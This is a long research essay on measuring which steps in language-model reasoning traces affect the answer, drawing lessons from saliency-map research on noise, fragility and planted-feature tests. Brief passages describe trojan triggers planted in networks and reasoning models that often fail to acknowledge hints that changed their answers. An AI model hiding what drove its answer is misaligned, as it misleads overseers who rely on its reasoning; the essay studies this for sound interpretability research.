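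When every step has an advantage of zero, we can conclude more than when every step scores zero under leave-one-out. Advantages add up across steps, so the outcome was as likely before the reasoning as after it. If either of two steps would settle the answer, the one the model writes first gets the credit.

Du and colleagues used this to study hints. They gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a remark suggesting which answer an expert would choose. Without the hint, 58% of responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. With the hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of these responses, the hint had probably settled the answer before the reasoning began. But this doesn't show that the model would have ignored reasoning that pointed the other way.

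### Verdict

The same failure occurs in reasoning traces, where it is probably worse than in images because traces repeat results and models can often restore a missing step. A leave-one-out score of zero means only that the model could reach the same answer without that one step. Researchers need more evidence before calling the step decorative.

The original remedies only partly work for reasoning steps. Shapley values give credit to redundant steps, but they take too many runs to calculate exactly and don't distinguish steps that can replace each other from steps that are all needed. The True Thinking Score is a compromise that takes less computation but has the same ambiguity.

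The most useful safeguard is to delete steps in groups. Testing every pair is usually impractical, so researchers should choose groups by their content, such as all the steps in the pens trace that contain 19. They should also delete all the low-scoring steps together, and compare each result with the result of deleting a random group of the same size. If the answer changes only when the whole group is deleted, the steps were redundant with each other. If it stays the same, the model can do without them, though it may be recomputing their content. Nikankin and colleagues' search for small sufficient sets already does this, because it tests each deletion with the previously deleted steps still missing.

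## Chance variation: would the same steps be marked again?

A step score is of little use if a second measurement would pick out different steps. Saliency maps had a related problem, in that an invisible change to a photograph could rearrange the map while the classifier's answer stayed the same.

### Invisible changes to a photograph

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for such changes in 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly. They changed each pixel value by no more than a small limit, such as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and required the predicted class to stay the same. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

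Even randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 changed the maps. On average, the old and new maps shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, whichever method produced them. Two unrelated maps would share about 2%, since a picture of the usual size has around 50,000 pixels. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so the noise mostly changed which pixels scored highest within the same regions.

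Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated which tiny changes would alter the map most and applied them over 300 rounds. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlights to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, but the attacks worked on them too.

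The function max(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. At (1.00, 1.01), the output is 1.01 and the slopes are 0 and 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. At (1.01, 1.00), the output is still 1.01, but x₁ gets all the credit. Both sets of slopes are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that, in their results, the methods measured the network's sensitivity correctly and the sensitivity itself changed abruptly. The change is still a problem for a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

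Images are especially vulnerable because they have so many inputs. Suppose a model depends on a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01. Raising every input by ε raises the sum by 100ε. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about ε.

### Averaging over noisy copies

A few months earlier, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had proposed a remedy for noisy maps. They followed one pixel's slope along a series of pictures that all looked the same to a person and that the network classified correctly, and found that the slope swung widely. An average over similar pictures should therefore be more informative than the slope at any one of them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient map M, repeats this n times and averages the results:

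SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

In the example of max(x₁, x₂), suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. At (1.00, 1.01), x₁ is the larger input in about 47% of the noisy copies, so SmoothGrad gives scores of 0.47 and 0.53. At (1.01, 1.00), the scores swap. The ranking still flips, but the scores now show that the two inputs matter about equally.

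A stable map can still be wrong. An edge detector's output is stable, for example, but it doesn't depend on the model at all. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no correct map for comparison, and they accept that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision. If so, averaging hides pixels that matter. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the copies share, which is why Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad failed their input-invariance test whenever the underlying method did.

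### Fifty rollouts per step

Resampled step scores vary for a different reason. The trace stays exactly the same, but researchers have to estimate the probability of an answer from a limited number of rollouts. The typical chance error of such an estimate, its standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true probability and n is the number of rollouts. With p = 0.5 and n = 50, it is about 0.07.

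A step's advantage is the difference between two of these estimates, one before the step and one after it. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single estimate, or 0.10. A step with no effect will seem to change the probability by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time.

Du and colleagues calculate that, with 50 rollouts, a real change must be about 28 points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a 10-point change that reliably would take about 392 rollouts at each step, or almost 118,000 for a 300-step trace.

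Testing many steps makes this worse. At a 5% error rate, a test will wrongly flag about 15 of 300 steps that have no effect. By Du and colleagues' count, only about 0.5% of steps are consequential when a small model uses its "thinking" mode, or one or two in 300. Most of the steps the test flagged would therefore be false alarms.

The false alarms can also look meaningful. The estimate after one step is also the estimate before the next, so if that estimate is too high by chance, the first step seems to help and the next seems to do harm. A reader could easily mistake this for a good idea followed by a blunder.

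Neuroscientists faced the same problem in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this with a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Some of the model's activations still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive.

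The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 300 steps, this raises the change needed for significance from about 20 points to about 38, which prevents false alarms but misses most real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged steps. It still requires strong evidence when very few steps matter.

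### Finding jumps in a trace

Du and colleagues get more information from the same rollouts by combining those from neighbouring steps. They assume piecewise constancy, meaning that the probability of the final answer stays level except for jumps at certain steps. Under this assumption, the size of each jump is that step's advantage, and every other step has an advantage of zero.

If the probability stays constant for 25 steps before a jump and 25 steps after it, each side has 1,250 rollouts instead of 50. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.10 to 0.02, which makes a jump of 10 percentage points easy to detect.

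The method works as follows:

1. **Count the successes.** At each point in the trace, run 50 rollouts and count how many end in the chosen answer. Leave out everything from the step that states the final answer onwards.
2. **Divide the trace into level segments.** A changepoint algorithm called PELT looks for the division that best fits the counts. It charges a fixed penalty for each boundary, since otherwise it could always improve the fit by adding more.
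3. **Set the penalty by simulation.** Generate 1,000 artificial traces with no jumps, and choose the smallest penalty that produces any boundary in at most 2% of them.
4. **Check the size of each jump.** Combine all the rollouts on each side of the boundary and work out which probabilities are compatible with the counts. Keep the boundary only if there is at least a 95% chance that the jump is larger than 10 points.
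5. **Check the location.** Slide the boundary along the trace, and discard it if another position would fit almost as well.

The cost of a segment with N rollouts and K successes is

−[K · log(K/N) + (N − K) · log(1 − K/N)]

A segment's cost depends only on its totals, so splitting it does not lower the total cost if both parts have the same success rate. The further apart the rates are, the more a split lowers the cost. For example, suppose the success rate is 60% for 10 steps and 70% for the next 10. Splitting the trace between them lowers the total cost by about 5.5. The usual penalty for a boundary was 6, so the algorithm would not add one. With 25 steps on each side, the split lowers the cost by about 13.8, and the algorithm would add a boundary.

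In the real traces, PELT found 17,310 boundaries when the chosen outcome was the trace's own answer. Of these, 10,061 passed the size check, and 7,563 also passed the location check. The median jump at those 7,563 boundaries was about 31 points.

Du and colleagues compared this method with separate tests of each step, using simulated traces for which they knew the right answer. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of model with "thinking" off and the smallest model with it on.

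| Method | Traces without jumps that got a false alarm (%) | 15-point jumps found (%) | 20-point jumps found (%) | 30-point jumps found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 0.01–0.04 | 46–54 | 73–77 | 96 |
| Separate tests | 14–25 | 18–19 | 38–42 | 81–82 |
| Separate tests with Benjamini–Hochberg correction | at most 0.2 | at most 1.3 | at most 4.8 | at most 33 |

The changepoint method is clearly better here, but the simulated traces were either level or had a single clean jump, which is exactly what the method assumes.

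### Checking on held-out rollouts

Nobody knows which steps matter in real traces, so Du and colleagues checked whether their findings would replicate. They randomly split the 50 rollouts at each point in half, selected steps using one half, and tested those steps on the other. The table gives the results when the outcome was the trace's own answer. The last two columns show the size of the effects in the held-out half as a proportion of their size in the half used for selection.

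| Model | Changepoints: replicated (%) | Separate tests: replicated (%) | Changepoints: remaining effect | Separate tests: remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.9 | 30.3 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4 | 28.9 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.7 | 26.9 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 97.1 | 10.3 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

When the outcome was the correct answer instead, the changepoint results were similar, and the rates for separate tests were 19% to 37% with "thinking" off and about 10% with it on.

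A real effect can fail to replicate. With only 25 rollouts at each point, a real change from 40% to 60% would be significant less than a third of the time. But the apparent effects also shrank, by 85% in the thinking model, which is strong evidence that most of the separate findings were noise. The largest of many noisy estimates tend to be the ones chance inflated most, and that inflation doesn't carry over to new rollouts.

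With "thinking" off, only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential on five sets of mathematics problems, and 2.3% on a sixth. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses about half of the 15-point jumps and discards any jump it can't attribute to a single step. But they are still low enough that a heatmap with dozens of bright steps looks suspicious, at least if brightness is supposed to mean a large change in the probability of the answer.

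### What pooling can miss

Combining neighbouring steps can smooth away real detail, just as combining noisy copies of a picture can. If one step raises the probability sharply and the next lowers it again, the changepoint method never marks either, because every segment must contain at least two points. A model that makes a mistake and corrects it immediately could produce this pattern. Du and colleagues report that such spikes were very rare compared with consequential steps, although 50 rollouts would reveal only large spikes.

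Gradual changes are a bigger problem. In simulations, the method marked a consequential step in 81% of traces when the probability climbed steadily over five steps, and in 67% when it climbed over ten. These marks are misleading because no single step was responsible for the rise.

A test for steady drift was positive in 11% to 15% of segments from real traces, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Du and colleagues also searched for the series of small jumps that a steady climb would produce. They found this pattern in at most 6.4% of traces when the outcome was the correct answer, and in 4% to 13% when the outcome was the trace's own answer, with the highest rate in the thinking model.

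Results for that model need particular caution. When it reached a wrong answer, its probability of giving that answer had risen gradually over many steps in 59% of cases and mostly in one step in 24%. A gradual rise can consist of several real jumps, so this doesn't contradict the method's assumption. But it fits Macar and colleagues' finding that hints usually influence reasoning a little at a time, and a search for single decisive steps is badly suited to that kind of influence.

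The replication rates don't rule out this error. If the method wrongly credits one step with a gradual climb in probability, the finding will still replicate, because the probability in the held-out rollouts will also be lower before that step and higher after it.

### Studies with few rollouts or few traces

Du and colleagues point out that Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for grading reasoning steps automatically, used 8 rollouts per step. By the same arithmetic, the standard error of a difference is about 25 percentage points. This can be acceptable for training, where errors average out over many thousands of steps, but it is far too large for judging one step.

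Nikankin and colleagues accepted a shortened trace if the model answered correctly in at least four of five samples. A trace that leads to the correct answer only 60% of the time would pass that test 34% of the time. If the search tried three such traces, at least one would pass 71% of the time. Retesting each final trace with fresh samples would show how many had passed by luck.

Bogdan and colleagues used 100 rollouts per sentence, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for the difference between two sets of rollouts. Their traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing each sentence at the 5% level would produce about 7 false alarms per trace if no sentence had an effect. The scores are KL divergences, which can't be negative, so noise raises them on average. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each set, a sentence with no effect gets an average score of about 0.01.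 If the similarity filter leaves only 10 rollouts in one set, the average is about 0.055.

This bias should favour calculations, since the filter removes more of their rollouts, so it is unlikely to explain why plans and expressions of doubt scored higher. That finding is also an average over many sentences, so rollout noise affects it much less than a claim about any one sentence.

The small number of problems is a more serious limit. The 20 traces came from ten problems, and sentences from the same trace are not independent evidence, so adding rollouts can't make up for having so few problems. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and again found that plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations. The repeat is useful support, but it used the same ten problems.

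Du and colleagues' results show that the kinds of steps that are consequential can depend on the choice of problems. In the thinking model's correct responses, expressions of doubt were most often consequential on two sets of competition problems, while calculations were most often consequential on grade-school problems.

### A different trace for the same question

Even a perfectly measured score describes only one trace. In the example about boxes of pens, the weaker model's plan may be decisive in one trace and absent from the next. Macar and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should study the whole distribution of traces a model could write, and that averaging over a handful is not enough to support causal claims.

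Whether to use rollouts to cover more traces or to score each sentence more precisely depends on the goal. Suppose the true effect of a certain kind of sentence varies between traces with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each trace contains one such sentence. With 20 traces, and 100 rollouts before each sentence and 100 after, the standard error of the average effect is about 4.7 points. With 500 traces, and one rollout before each sentence and one after, it is about 3.3 points, with a quarter as many rollouts in total.

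Macar and colleagues followed this logic in their study of job applications, giving up precision about individual traces to better estimate what usually happens.

Du and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 180 questions, so their data could also show whether the same idea tends to be decisive across a model's responses to the same question. The split-half test can't measure this, because both halves start from the same trace.

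### Verdict

Chance variation is a serious problem for resampled step scores, though it has a different cause from the instability of saliency maps. Gradient and attention scores don't have sampling error, because repeating the calculation on the same trace gives the same result. They could still be as fragile as the saliency maps Ghorbani and colleagues attacked, and apparently nobody has attacked step scores in the same way. A first test would be to reword a step slightly without changing the answer's probability, and see whether the ranking of steps changes.

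Pooling rollouts from neighbouring steps is the counterpart of SmoothGrad's averaging, and it carries the same risk of a stable but misleading result. A study that marks individual steps should correct for the number of steps it tested. It should also use one set of rollouts to choose the steps and another to estimate their effects. Even finished studies could do this by splitting their existing rollouts in half. To support claims about how a model usually reasons, researchers also need to repeat the analysis on new traces and new questions.

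## Convincing explanations and tests with a known answer

Fresh rollouts can show that a step score is repeatable, but not that it is right. People have often judged explanations just by looking at them and asking whether they make sense.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give an example of how a convincing explanation can be wrong. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some of which come from a specialised cancer centre that stamps the time in one corner. The centre has more cancer patients than a general hospital, so the timestamp predicts cancer, and the network may learn to rely on it. If it does, a correct saliency map would highlight the corner and look broken, while a wrong map that highlighted the patient's tissue would satisfy a doctor. Agreement with human judgement is therefore evidence only that an explanation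 is plausible.

### When explanations disagree

Sensible-looking explanations can also contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to the same BERT classifier and the same sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the classifier reacted to people's names would not know whether this example supported the suspicion.

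In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said they ran into disagreements between explanation methods in their day-to-day work. They often used ad hoc rules of thumb to decide which explanation to believe, and the study calls for principled measures for telling reliable explanations from unreliable ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This could reduce confusion, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

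Researchers who score reasoning steps have the same problem, since scores from attention, blocking and resampling correlate only weakly. They need test cases where they know the right answer before applying any method.

### Planting a feature in pictures

It is hard to know what a network uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced a benchmark built from models whose relative reliance on different features was supposed to be known. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to recognise backgrounds can ignore the object in front, even when the object also predicts the label. On a similar dataset of dogs and birds, they found that a network could do well with either the animal alone or the background alone, so it was unclear which map was correct.

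They solved this by making every other feature useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels by coin toss, so the species did not predict the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time, so one that is right more than 95% of the time on 200 test pictures must be using it.

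Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed that mark. For each of the 70, they computed the share of a map's total score that fell inside the altered region, which should have been close to 100%. None of the five methods came close consistently. The best, SHAP, averaged 69%, but a map that spread its score evenly would have averaged 40%, because the region covered 40% of the picture on average.

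The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing, although a network can base its decision on either. Step scores have the same limitation. If a model goes wrong because it never checked its work, the missing check can't receive a score.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so they must have used these words. The words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention in the first classifier, and 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. As in the 2019 debate, the attention might have gone to neighbouring hidden states that carried the information, but anyone who read the weights as scores for words would have missed the only words that predicted the labels.

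### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues inserted invented words into real texts so that those words determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined it. In the second, that word did so only if another special word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label.

They checked that the shortcut had worked before they tested any attribution method. Models trained with the shortcut were almost 100% accurate on texts that all contained it, while models trained without it were right half the time on the same texts. The models trained with the shortcut must therefore have relied on the planted words.

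The table gives the percentage of each method's top-ranked words that were planted, for short film-review sentences. The percentage covers the top word for the first shortcut and the top two words for the others. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions on copies of the text with random words hidden.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
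|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the slopes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| Gradient, average of the slopes | 41 | 44 | 42 | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder reference | 71 | 58 | 71 | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 100 | 84 | 85 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM on the two-word shortcuts. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn hundreds of slopes into one number, yet for BERT one finds nearly all the planted words and the other misses more than half. Changing the reference from zeros to a placeholder raised the single-word result for integrated gradients on BERT from 29% to 71%.

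This slightly supports ranking reasoning steps by gradient. Nikankin and colleagues also use the length of the gradient, and BERT is closer in design to a reasoning model than an LSTM is. But BERT chose between two labels, and each result comes from a single trained model.

### Sixteen methods against a blank map

A trojan is a feature planted in a network for a malicious purpose. Someone trains the network to behave normally except when a small trigger, such as a patch, appears in the picture. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses trojans to test 16 attribution methods. This test needs only one network, whereas ROAR needs a new one for every altered dataset.

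The correct map is 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The benchmark measures the average distance between this map and each method's map, and compares the methods with an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods were closer to the correct map than the edge detector most of the time, but all except one were further from it than the blank map almost every time. The exception was Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 method, which covers parts of the picture.

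The blank map is an odd baseline, because a map can rank the trigger first and still score worse. Suppose the trigger covers 2% of the picture. A blank map then has an average error of 0.02. A map that gives the trigger 1 and everything else 0.05 has an average error of 0.049, even though a person would spot the trigger in it immediately. Yet a map that highlighted one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat the blank map. The result shows that the maps gave a lot of score to pixels outside the trigger, but not that they were useless for finding it. Counting how many of the top-ranked pixels lie on the trigger, as Bastings and colleagues did with words, would be a more direct test of whether the maps find it.

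### Can readers see which steps matter?

The two self-checks from the geometry solution suggest that even a careful reader of reasoning steps needs scores, because they read alike but only one of them changed the probability of the final answer. A reader might find the wrong sign by reworking the coordinates of point A, but not from the wording of the sentence alone.

Du and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with language models as the readers. Four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters received the question, the correct answer, a small model's entire response and one step from that response. They estimated how much the step had changed the probability of the response's final answer. Du and colleagues then ranked the steps by these estimates and checked whether the consequential ones came first.

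They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of consequential steps among the top-ranked ones, averaged over different cut-offs. Only about 2% of steps were consequential, so a random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. To find a realistic maximum, they ranked the steps using half of the rollouts and scored that ranking against labels from the other half. This "noise ceiling" was about 0.6.

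The smallest judge scored 0.021, no better than chance. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On a separate set of competition problems, it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling for that set. Du and colleagues also had the judges estimate the probability of the answer after each step, then took the difference between consecutive estimates. This method did no better than chance with judges of any size.

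Some of this weakness might come from a lack of training on the task, so they trained the same four models as "critics" on the rollout results. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a right answer, which is 10% to 20% of the ceiling. The gap was wider for the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest. In wrong responses, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%, compared with 8% to 16% in right responses, where the ceiling was 72%. Larger critics were hardly better than the smallest one.

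Du and colleagues warn that the contrast may be partly spurious. In wrong responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, and that step is easy to recognise without understanding the reasoning. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the idea that makes a solution work.

Another of their results fits the first explanation. When they changed the outcome from the response's own answer to the correct answer, the critics did worse overall, and relative to chance they did at least as well on right responses as on wrong ones. The change affects the labels only for wrong responses, because for right responses the two outcomes are the same. A step that invents a wrong answer makes that answer much more likely, but it barely affects the probability of the correct answer if that was already very unlikely. Changing the outcome therefore removes an easy case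 from the test. A simple control would be a rule that always picks the step stating the answer. If it matched the critics on wrong responses, their success there would mean very little.

The results for right responses are more discouraging, because that is where a reader might hope to find the step that solved the problem. They agree with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that Gemini's choice of steps was worse than random order, although the two studies define importance differently. Neither study tested people. People would probably not do much better on hundreds of steps of competition mathematics, but nobody seems to have checked.

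### Blaming a step in hindsight

A comparison with measured effects is reliable only if the measurements are. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) discovered this problem in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, after they had written down their predictions. They studied agents that search a software project for the files responsible for a reported problem. A language-model judge read each trace and picked the step most to blame. To estimate the cause, the researchers restarted the agent eight times from each of several points in the trace and looked for the point at which its results got worse.

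They had predicted that the judge and the causal estimate would name different steps in 40% to 75% of traces. The actual figure was 97.1% (68 of 70 traces). They first recorded this as support for their prediction that judges pick the wrong steps.

They later withdrew that reading because the causal estimates turned out to be mostly noise, so the comparison provides no evidence for or against the judge. Of 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none survived correction for the number of tests. The estimate in effect picked one of about five points at random, while the judge chose among about 20 steps. Two random choices would name the same step about one time in 20, so we would expect three or four matches in 70 traces, and there were two.

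Some steps may still have mattered. Eight restarts can detect only very large effects, and the agents found all the right files in about 94% of tasks, which left little room for any step to make a difference. He and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the withdrawal in detail. Any study that compares judges with resampled scores could make the same error, and the split-half ceiling that Du and colleagues used is a good protection against it. If scores from half of the rollouts can't predict scores from the other half, they are too unreliable to compare a judge with.

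He and colleagues replaced the comparison with a test that needs no causal estimate. They showed the same judge either the first part of a trace or all of it. When the judge saw the whole trace, it blamed a later step in 59 of 70 cases, and the average position of the blamed step moved from 21% to 75% of the way through the trace. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set of traces. He and colleagues conclude that hindsight biases judges towards late steps.

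Part of this shift seems to be built into the test, because a judge that sees only the first part can't blame a later step. If the cut came halfway and both judges chose at random, the average position of the blamed step would still move from 25% to 50%. He and colleagues corrected a related flaw, where the cut's position had depended on the causal estimate, but fixing the cut in advance doesn't remove this one. A fairer test would let the judge choose only among the early steps both times and vary whether it could see the later ones.

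Their description of what the judge picks is more convincing. When the judge could see the whole trace, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps. Those steps were clearly relevant to the solution, but such a step may have changed nothing if the agent would have found the file a moment later anyway. Du and colleagues' judges also saw the complete response, so they may have made the same kind of choice.

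### Hints as a known answer

For a reasoning trace, the closest thing to a watermark is a hint in the question. Du and colleagues used moral dilemmas from posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The hint was an expert's opinion, which was always the opposite of what most readers thought. Adding it cut the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%.

With the hint, 58 of the 100 answers changed to the expert's view, 37 had already matched it and 5 still differed from it. The drop in consequential steps appeared among the 37 as well as the 58, so the hint seems to have settled the answer early even when it didn't change it. In the other five cases, the reasoning looked about the same with and without the hint, though five is too few to support a conclusion. Du and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, so some of the 58 might have changed by chance.

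These traces could be used to test other scores. A method meant to find the steps that decided an answer should find fewer of them when a hint has already decided it, so the method would fail if its heatmap looked equally bright with and without the hint.

The test works for whole responses, but it doesn't identify the right *step*, and often no step mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

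Where hints work gradually, as Macar and colleagues found, there may be no single right step to find.

### Problems with known dependencies

Researchers could instead write problems whose structure they know. Garcia's solutions without answer lines are a start, because the early steps supply quantities that all the later ones need. But the structure of a problem can differ from the structure of a model's computation. In the pens problem, 24 − 5 depends on 3 × 8 = 24, yet a strong model can work out the 24 without writing it down.

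Zhou and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for images by removing every other source of information. The same idea should work for traces. Suppose a model must first choose a random number between 1 and 1,000, then do a few calculations with it. The number doesn't exist anywhere until the model writes it, so the final answer must depend on that step. If the choice is close to random, the chance of any particular answer is about 1 in 1,000 before the step and close to 1 after it.

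Resampling should give this step nearly all the credit. Blocking attention to it should disrupt the next calculation. Deleting it should make that calculation much less likely, provided no other step repeats the number. A method that failed here would be hard to trust on less obvious cases. Researchers could then make the test harder by repeating the number, splitting it between two steps or adding a decoy number that the model never uses. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with words, putting uninformative grammatical articles in one half of a review and articles that revealed the label in the other. Attention was sometimes higher on the uninformative ones.

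### When the test repeats the method

When there is no known answer, many studies delete the parts that a method ranks highest and measure the damage. Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT this way, plotting how far a step's log-probability fell as they deleted more of the highest-ranked earlier parts. The method's score is the area under this "perturbation curve". The table gives scores for grade-school maths problems, where higher is better. The last column shows the best score among several rankings by language models.

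| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | Attention blocking | Language model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3, 8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

By default, AttriCoT scores a part by how much the log-probability falls when that part alone is missing. The first point on the curve repeats this measurement for the top-ranked part. No other ranking can do better at that point, because AttriCoT has already tested deleting each part on its own and ranked the most damaging deletion first. If the effects of deletions simply added up, its ranking would also be the best possible at every later point.

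Deletions interact, so the result was not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that attention blocking describes the model's reasoning less accurately. A test that blocked attention to the top-ranked steps would presumably favour attention blocking, just as the ranking of pixel methods in Picard and colleagues' tests changed with what replaced the removed pixels.

The language models' rankings are at a further disadvantage because their task wasn't specific to deletion. They had to rank steps by importance for producing a later step, which they could reasonably have taken to mean something other than the effect of deleting each step. The comparison also lacks a random ranking, so we can't tell whether the models' rankings contained any useful information, which is worth knowing given how Gemini did against random order.

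To avoid this circularity, researchers can test each method with an intervention it doesn't use. They could resample the steps AttriCoT ranks highest and see whether the answer changes, or delete the steps with the highest advantage. A method that did well on a test designed around a competing method would have much better support.

### From planted cases to natural traces

A planted feature is usually obvious, confined to one place and strong enough to decide the output by itself. Influences in a natural trace are rarely like that. They can build up over many steps or come from several steps with the same content.

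Bastings and colleagues found that a method can do well on one planted case and badly on a slightly more complicated one. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the planted word every time when that word alone decided the label. Its precision on long film reviews fell to 35% when the word counted only in the presence of another, although the model design and the reviews were the same. A method that finds a planted random number might do just as badly on a plan whose effects appear 28 sentences later.

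Planting can also change the model. Zhou et al. and Bastings et al. trained new models on altered data, and a model that has learned to rely on one invented word may be easier to explain than one that hasn't. Hints and random numbers avoid this problem because they change only the prompt, so researchers can use them with existing reasoning models.

Failing a planted test is therefore stronger evidence against a method than passing is evidence for it. The test plants the only thing that could have mattered, so missing it is a clear error, but finding it shows only that the method works in the easiest case. Zhou and colleagues recommend running such tests before using a method on a real model, which seems the right role for them.

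### Verdict

The same failure occurs with reasoning steps, and is probably worse because the steps are readable. Language models that read a trace are poor at identifying the steps that changed the answer, and training them helps mainly where the answer line may reveal which steps those are. The importance of a step that sounds decisive should count as a guess until someone has measured the step's effect.

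Tests with a known answer could in principle be used for reasoning steps too, but researchers have built few so far. Hints provide a known answer for a whole response but rarely for a single step. Problems in which some information appears in only one step would fill that gap and take little compute. Until such tests are common, studies that compare judges with measured scores should report how well those scores predict a repeat of the same measurement. Studies that rely on perturbation curves should also include a random ranking and at least one intervention that none of the competing methods uses.
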